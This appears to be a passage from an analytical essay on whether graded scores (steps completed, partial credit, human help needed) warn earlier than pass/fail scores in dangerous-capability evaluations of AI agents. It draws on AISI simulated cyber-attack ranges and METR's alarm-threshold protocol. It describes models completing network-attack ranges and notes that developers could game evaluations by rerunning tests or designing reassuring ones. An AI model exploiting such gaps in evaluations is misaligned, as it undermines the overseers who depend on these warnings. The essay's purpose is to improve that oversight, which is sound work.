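GPT-4o and Llama needed fairly similar numbers of interventions, but people did almost four times as many steps for Llama. The number of steps is more informative, because a single intervention can be one click or most of the task. People did 11% of the steps they would have needed alone with GPT-4o, and 42% with Llama. Three of the researchers acted as the users, and people less familiar with the system might have stepped in more or less often.

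The time experts spend helping an agent depends heavily on how the agent asks for help. In Wang, He and Lu's *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), ten people with Minecraft experience helped an agent that got stuck in the game. On hard tasks, the agent alone succeeded 10% of the time. When the experts got only a log of its actions, they spent 310 seconds per task and raised its success rate to 68%. When a second model asked them questions and turned their answers into a plan, they spent 79 seconds per task and raised it to 82%. The same agent played the game in both cases, so an evaluator who measured its ability by human time would have got two very different results.

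The rule for when to ask for help also matters. For one hard task, Wang and colleagues varied how many times in a row the agent could fail before it asked. Raising the limit from one to three cut the human share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. Beyond three, the success rate fell sharply.

If the agent decides when to ask for help, it may make few requests only because it doesn't notice its own problems. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, tests whether agents notice such problems, using coding tasks with missing or contradictory information. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of an agent's questions that are relevant and the share of the obstacles that it asks about. An agent that asks ten questions, four of which address four of the task's five obstacles, has shares of 0.4 and 0.8 and scores 0.53. Leading agents that could solve the tasks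 with complete information did badly when they had to find out what was missing.

Companies can count interventions in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff intervened 5.4 times per session with its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop is consistent with the agent needing less help, but staff may also have trusted it more or given it different work. Among users in general, experienced ones interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns and new ones in 5%, largely because experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and step in when something goes wrong. A rise in interruptions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has got worse.

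For questions about misuse, human time has a practical meaning that bits lack, because an evaluator can test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with an hour of a specialist's help. But time measures how long the expert spends helping, which may differ greatly from how much the help contributes. In the weather station task, an expert can type that the clock is wrong in a few seconds and spare the agent the hardest part of its work.

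## Whether graded scores give earlier warning than pass/fail scores

Graded scores, such as partial credit, the number of steps completed or the amount of help needed, give an evaluator something to measure while the success rate is still zero. Whether they also give early warning depends mostly on which parts of a task are hard.

### Two tasks with ten steps

Imagine two tasks, each with ten steps that an agent must complete in order. A run ends at the first failure.

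In the first task, all the steps are equally hard. If an agent passes each one with probability *q*, it completes *q* + *q*² + … + *q*¹⁰ steps on average and finishes with probability *q*¹⁰.

In the second task, only step six is hard, and every agent passes each of the other nine every time it reaches them. If an agent passes step six with probability *p*, it completes 5 + 5*p* steps on average and finishes the task with probability *p*.

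| Agent | Average steps completed | Full success | Chance that ten runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, 50% reliable | 1.0 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Equal steps, 70% reliable | 2.3 | 3% | 75% |
| Equal steps, 80% reliable | 3.6 | 11% | 32% |
| Equal steps, 90% reliable | 5.9 | 35% | 1% |
| Never passes step six | 5.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Passes step six 1% of the time | 5.05 | 1% | 90% |
| Passes step six 30% of the time | 6.5 | 30% | 3% |

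If all steps are equally hard, the average number of steps completed more than doubles, from 1.0 to 2.3, while ten pass/fail runs would usually still show no successes. If only step six is hard, successive models complete exactly five steps until one gets past it. The step count and the success rate then rise together, so the count gives no earlier warning.

An evaluator can't tell from an average of five completed steps alone whether the steps are equally hard or one step blocks progress. If they are equally hard, that average implies about 87% reliability per step and full success in about a quarter of runs. The average is also five if every run fails at step six, but then the success rate is zero.

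Where runs stop is more informative than their average score. If each step succeeds 87% of the time, 13% of runs fail at the first step and the rest stop at various later steps. If one step is a bottleneck, every run stops there. Once the evaluator knows which step that is, testing it many times from a prepared start makes more sense than continuing to count the five easy steps before it.

Even on the task with equal steps, the advantage of graded scores is smaller than it appears in the table, because step counts vary a lot between runs. An evaluator needs about 80 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2.3 to 3.6 steps. With that many runs, there is a 90% chance that even the weaker agent has finished at least once, which a pass/fail score would show. The advantage is clearer on longer tasks. With 32 equal steps, raising reliability on each step from 80% to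 90% increases the average number of steps completed from 4.0 to 8.7, while full success rises only from 0.08% to 3%.

### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a real task of this length. It is a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, doing so in 3 of 10 runs and completing 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

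Most of the rise in the average from 16 to 22 steps came from runs that finished. Mythos Preview's three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, only about two more than Opus 4.6. Before then, no model had averaged 28 or 30 steps without finishing.

These figures don't fit well with the steps being equally hard. If they were, an average of 16 out of 32 steps would imply that Opus 4.6 finishes about 22% of its runs, and it would have only about a 9% chance of failing ten in a row. The unfinished runs would also have stopped sooner, after about 12 steps for Opus 4.6 and 14 for Mythos Preview. Each discrepancy could be luck, but both suggest that some steps around the middle or later were unusually hard. Some runs may also have stopped because they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, since scores were still rising at that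 point.

In March 2026, the best model completed half the steps on average and got further with more tokens, so an observer could reasonably have forecast improvement. But the observer could not have told from that average whether the model was about to finish the task or would be stuck at step 17 for years.

Suppose the observer had set an alarm to go off when a model's average number of steps reached a threshold. With a threshold of 16, Opus 4.6 would have set it off in February, about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. A threshold of 20 would have given no warning, because the first model to pass 20 was also the first to finish. With a threshold of 24, the alarm would not have gone off even when Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs. In hindsight 16 was a good choice, but the step counts available in March gave no reason to choose it over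 24.

AISI's second range (its term for a simulated network) centers on systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers and couldn't complete the range. AISI therefore warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. When an agent gets stuck near the start of a task, the result doesn't show how well it could have done the later steps.

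Soon afterwards, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the second range in 3 of 10 runs and the first in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10. Neither post gives step counts for the second range, so readers can't check whether the earlier version had been getting closer. The improvement came without a new model release, so an evaluator who tested only newly named models would have missed it.

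Step counts may be more useful for forecasting the progress of models that trail the leaders. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, did about as well on the 32-step range as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI dates Opus 4.5 to November 2025 and GLM-5.2 to June 2026. The leading closed models took about five months to go from Opus 4.5's level to first completing the range. Assuming downloadable models improve at the same pace, one would finish it around November 2026. This forecast requires no assumption about how hard the remaining steps are.

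### From no successes to twelve out of twelve

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with its cyber safeguards switched off. By the same reasoning as for straight failures, 12 successes put its true success rate at 78% or more.

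Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". This seems to me the strongest evidence against relying on graded scores for warning, since AISI designs the ranges and can study every run in detail. It isn't conclusive, because AISI may have formed that expectation before it saw GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. The number of steps completed would have given a usable signal if those attempts stopped in many places and some got near the end, but it could not have given a warning if they all stopped at one step.

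Forecasts based on pass/fail scores didn't do well either. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts need. This measure counts only full successes, on separate, mostly shorter tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

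The trend would have been badly misleading about when a model would first complete the 32-step range. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a task length of 16 minutes. The range's 20 hours are 75 times as long, or 6.2 doublings, which would take 29 months at the faster rate. A model first completed the range about six months after that release. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the trend is for 80% reliability with at most 2.5 million tokens, while Mythos Preview finished 30% of its runs with up to 100 million. But a 30% success rate still matters to someone worried about a single successful attack.

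The score has since hit a ceiling. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold.

### Partial credit before and after training

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) instead compares the same models at three points in their training. NorthCUA is a family of three models that operate a computer through its screen. Its developers tested them on OSWorld 2.0 after broad training on screen use, again after further training on complete, verified examples of long tasks, and again after reinforcement learning, in which the models practised and learned from their own successes and failures.

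The last column of the table again gives the average credit per unfinished task.

| Model | Stage | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Broad training | 0.9% | 24.2% | 23.5% |
| Nano | Long examples | 12.0% | 40.9% | 32.8% |
| Nano | Reinforcement learning | 13.0% | 45.6% | 37.5% |
| Mini | Broad training | 2.8% | 25.6% | 23.5% |
| Mini | Long examples | 18.5% | 46.3% | 34.1% |
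| Mini | Reinforcement learning | 18.5% | 50.1% | 38.8% |
| Pro | Broad training | 9.3% | 30.6% | 23.5% |
| Pro | Long examples | 27.3% | 63.6% | 49.9% |
| Pro | Reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 66.8% | 52.2% |

After broad training, the models earned 24% to 31% of the credit but completed only 1% to 9% of the tasks. One more stage of training raised the completion rate to between 12% and 27%. The early partial credit can look like an early sign of this increase, because the models could already do parts of many tasks that they later finished.

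The three models each earned 23.5% credit on their unfinished tasks, but Nano's completion rate then rose by 11 percentage points and Pro's by 18. The early completion rates of 0.9%, 2.8% and 9.3% already put the models in the right order, though the 0.9% represents a single task. Credit on unfinished tasks added nothing to that ranking. Pro had completed more of the easy tasks, however, so its 23.5% came from a slightly harder set of unfinished tasks.

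Reinforcement learning then raised Mini's partial credit by 3.8 points with no net gain in completed tasks. Nano gained 4.7 points of credit and one completed task. These results suggest that a rise in credit doesn't always mean more completions, but changes of a task or two out of 108 are too small to show that the extra credit was worthless.

Pass/fail scores can also rise while graded scores stay flat. When *OSWORLD 2.0* let Claude Opus 4.7 issue several actions per step instead of one, the model's completion rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, or about five tasks, while its average partial credit went from 49.1% to 48.9%. This modest change in the agent software apparently let the model finish tasks it had previously left incomplete.

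Partial scores can still predict later partial scores. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten model versions on 71 long research and engineering tasks in ten categories. They fitted curves to the scores from about the first 60% of each run and predicted the average scores for the rest. The curves also used the models' results on 29 other benchmarks. The typical error was 2.3 points out of 100, compared with 3.1 for assuming that the last score wouldn't change.

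That is a real but small improvement, over hours instead of months. Between the first and last parts of the runs, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, but the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. Models with similar early scores could also end with very different ones, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did on formal mathematics. Zheng and colleagues were predicting averages, which can rise entirely because of tasks on which the model is already doing well, without bringing the first success on any unsolved task closer.

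### Ranking agents that mostly fail

Even if a graded score can't predict when the first success will come, it might show which agent is most likely to achieve it. Across a wide range of abilities, partial credit and completion rank agents in nearly the same order. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* lists both scores for 14 models on all 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, from a small model that completed none to Claude Fable 5.1, which completed 41.7%. Of the 91 pairs of models, 88 are in the same order on both scores, two are reversed and one is tied on completion. The scores agree this closely even though the results come from different teams with somewhat different settings.

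Partial credit is less reliable for comparing models with similar scores. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.3-Flash and NorthCUA-Mini all earned between 48% and 51% of the credit, but completed 13.0%, 14.8% and 18.5% of the tasks, respectively.

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedLab*, compared the two kinds of score on physical experiments. Their agents control a robot arm in a simulated laboratory and have to find out, for example, the concentration of an acid or the focal length of a lens. Nobody tells the agent how to do the experiment. A run can pass six milestones:

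1. The robot acts on the apparatus.
2. The apparatus is ready for a measurement.
3. The agent takes a first valid reading.
4. It has enough valid readings.
5. Its answer is accurate and rests on those readings.
6. It has put everything back in place.

The milestones differ slightly for the five tasks in which the agent has to build or tune something as well as it can. Each milestone adds to a *process score* from 0 to 100.

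Over all 35 tasks, the seven agents rank in the same order by process score as by success rate, apart from a tie. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a process score of 64.4 and succeeded 41.4% of the time. The worst, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 16.3 and never succeeded. Gao and colleagues conclude that the stronger agents also get further in the runs they fail.

Some of that agreement is automatic, because a successful run raises both scores. If each success counts as 100, failed runs averaged about 39 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 42 for GPT-6 Astra and 38 for GPT-6.1 Sol, while the other four agents' averages were between 15 and 29. The conclusion therefore holds when comparing the top three agents with the other four, but not within the top three.

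On the 12 advanced experiments, GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often than GPT-6.1 Sol (25.0% against 16.7%) but had a lower process score (46.2 against 50.8). The published percentages are consistent with two runs per task. If so, Astra had two more successes than Sol in 24 runs each, and either ranking could be correct.

Process scores matter most for agents that never succeed, but there is very little evidence about those agents. Four agents failed every run of the five building and tuning tasks. Their process scores were 30 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.8-Max, and 16 each for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. When Gao and colleagues gave these agents ready-made skills for handling objects, DeepSeek's success rate rose to 10%. Kimi's did too, although it had tied for the lowest process score, and the other two agents stayed at zero. But 10% is probably one successful run, so this is barely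 a test of whether process scores predict later success.

Another of their experiments found that handling objects was a bottleneck. On five of the tasks, DeepSeek and Kimi succeeded in none of their runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 20%. Giving the models a written method with all the formulas didn't change these rates. When software carried out every physical operation for them, the rates rose to 80% for DeepSeek, 70% for Kimi and 90% for GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek and Kimi could evidently plan these experiments and interpret the readings, but couldn't reliably grasp and place things. Their skill at handling objects is therefore much more useful for forecasting when they will succeed alone than their average over six milestones.

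### Setting an alarm below the threshold

Evaluators who want time to act set an alarm at a score below the capability threshold. The distance between the two is the *safety margin*, and it has to cover any gain in capability that could occur before the next evaluation.

METR set out how this might work in an example protocol from 2024 for models that could do serious harm without human help. Its score counts full successes on tasks of increasing length. Level 0 holds tasks that take a person 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 those that take 4 to 16 minutes, and so on up to level 6, which ends at 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages. If the total is *L*, the score in hours is

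*H* = 4^*L* / 60

If an agent's success rates are 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero on the last two, they add up to 3.34, which converts to 1.7 hours. METR wanted a continuous, evenly spaced score so that people could extrapolate it and express a margin in the same units, but it hadn't tested whether the score rises smoothly.

To set the alarm, a developer first decides how much risk is acceptable and the minimum score a dangerous agent would need. The developer then adjusts the model's measured score upwards to allow for further training and for *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform at its best through better prompts, software or fine-tuning. Under METR's protocol, the developer compares this adjusted score with the threshold, which is equivalent to comparing the raw score with a lower alarm.

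Suppose the threshold is 16 hours and the developer tests its models every six months, allowing a factor of 2 for better elicitation and 1.5 for measurement error. If scores double every eight months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 between tests, so the alarm should be at 16 / (1.7 × 2 × 1.5), or about 3.2 hours. If they double every 4.7 months, it should be at 2.2 hours. Both doubling times are AISI estimates for cyber tasks, made three months apart. If the doubling time then fell to three months, a model that scored just below the 2.2-hour alarm could, with the same allowances, reach 26 hours by the next test.

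A margin like this is only as reliable as the growth rate behind it, and for a step count it is hard even to say what the growth rate would be. On AISI's first range, an increase of six steps took the success rate from zero in ten runs to 30%. On a task with a bottleneck, an increase of a fraction of a step could raise the success rate by as much.

Chance can also affect whether an evaluation triggers a warning. METR's protocol requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below the threshold. If it doesn't, the developer must either run the tests again, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as having crossed it. METR advises against using a single success as the trigger because the result is so noisy. An agent with a 5% success rate has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs, so two identical evaluations would give different results almost half the time.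 A developer could also repeat the test until it got the result it wanted.

However, that objection is about reliability, and some dangers require only one success. METR's tasks were mostly routine ones that an agent would have to do dependably, dozens of times, before it could cause harm. For a task the agent only has to complete once, METR suggested giving it perhaps ten times the resources and letting it decide how to use them.

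A *missed alarm* is a success with no earlier alarm, or with one that came too late to be useful. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false alarms.

Suppose models will solve 20 of 100 unsolved tasks within a year. Flagging tasks when they reach 40% partial credit catches 16 of those 20, but also flags 40 of the other 80, so only 29% of the flagged tasks will be solved. Raising the threshold to 70% flags 8 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80. Half of the flagged tasks will then be solved, but the threshold misses 12 of the 20.

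Whether graded or pass/fail scores are better depends on how people respond to a warning. METR suggested that the first response should often be to pause and build better tests, which is much less burdensome than full safeguards and makes a fairly high rate of false alarms tolerable. METR also acknowledged that a developer under commercial pressure might design the new tests to give reassuring results.

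METR set a very low provisional alarm threshold of one hour. It considered a catastrophe unlikely if a model scored below that, even allowing for four times as much training computation. Leading models have almost certainly passed the threshold since, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Low partial scores don't guarantee safety either, because models quickly went from low marks to nearly full marks on the USA Mathematical Olympiad.

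### A fair test of lead time

The cases above are mostly stories about single tasks, and it is easy to find a warning in a story once one knows how it ended. To find out whether graded scores give earlier warning, someone would have to compare them with pass/fail scores on many tasks, including tasks that stayed unsolved:

1. Collect tasks that no current model can finish, and fix the checkpoints before anyone has seen a model succeed.
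2. Set the alarm levels, and the period within which a success must follow, using a separate group of older tasks.
3. Run each new model on every task with the same software and limits. Spend as much computation on extra pass/fail runs as on the graded measure.
4. Stop on a date chosen in advance, and count the tasks that are still unsolved.

Measures should be compared by how early they give warning at the same rate of false alarms, because an evaluator can get earlier warning from any measure by lowering its alarm threshold. The comparison should include extra pass/fail runs, because a few hundred are enough to find a success rate of 1% or 2%, which is itself an early warning of reliable success. It should also include the trend on shorter tasks, which needs no checkpoints.

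The same design works for prepared starts, with the pass rate at the hardest step as the signal, and for a series of hints, with the number of hints as the signal. I expect the pass rate at a known bottleneck to do better than an average over all steps, for the reason the ten-step example shows, but I don't know of a study that has tested this.

Much of this work could be done with old models. AISI's first post plots step counts on the 32-step range for nine models, going back to GPT-4o. Cybench includes eight models' answers to its guiding questions from 2024. A researcher could check whether the puzzles on which those models answered the most questions were the first that later models solved. Hindsight could bias this work, because people who know how a task was solved will tend to choose checkpoints that lead neatly to the solution.

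Either way, the test needs many tasks, and AISI's three ranges provide only three first successes. Even if a measure gave timely warning of 24 out of 30 first successes, the 95% interval for its true rate would be 61% to 92%.
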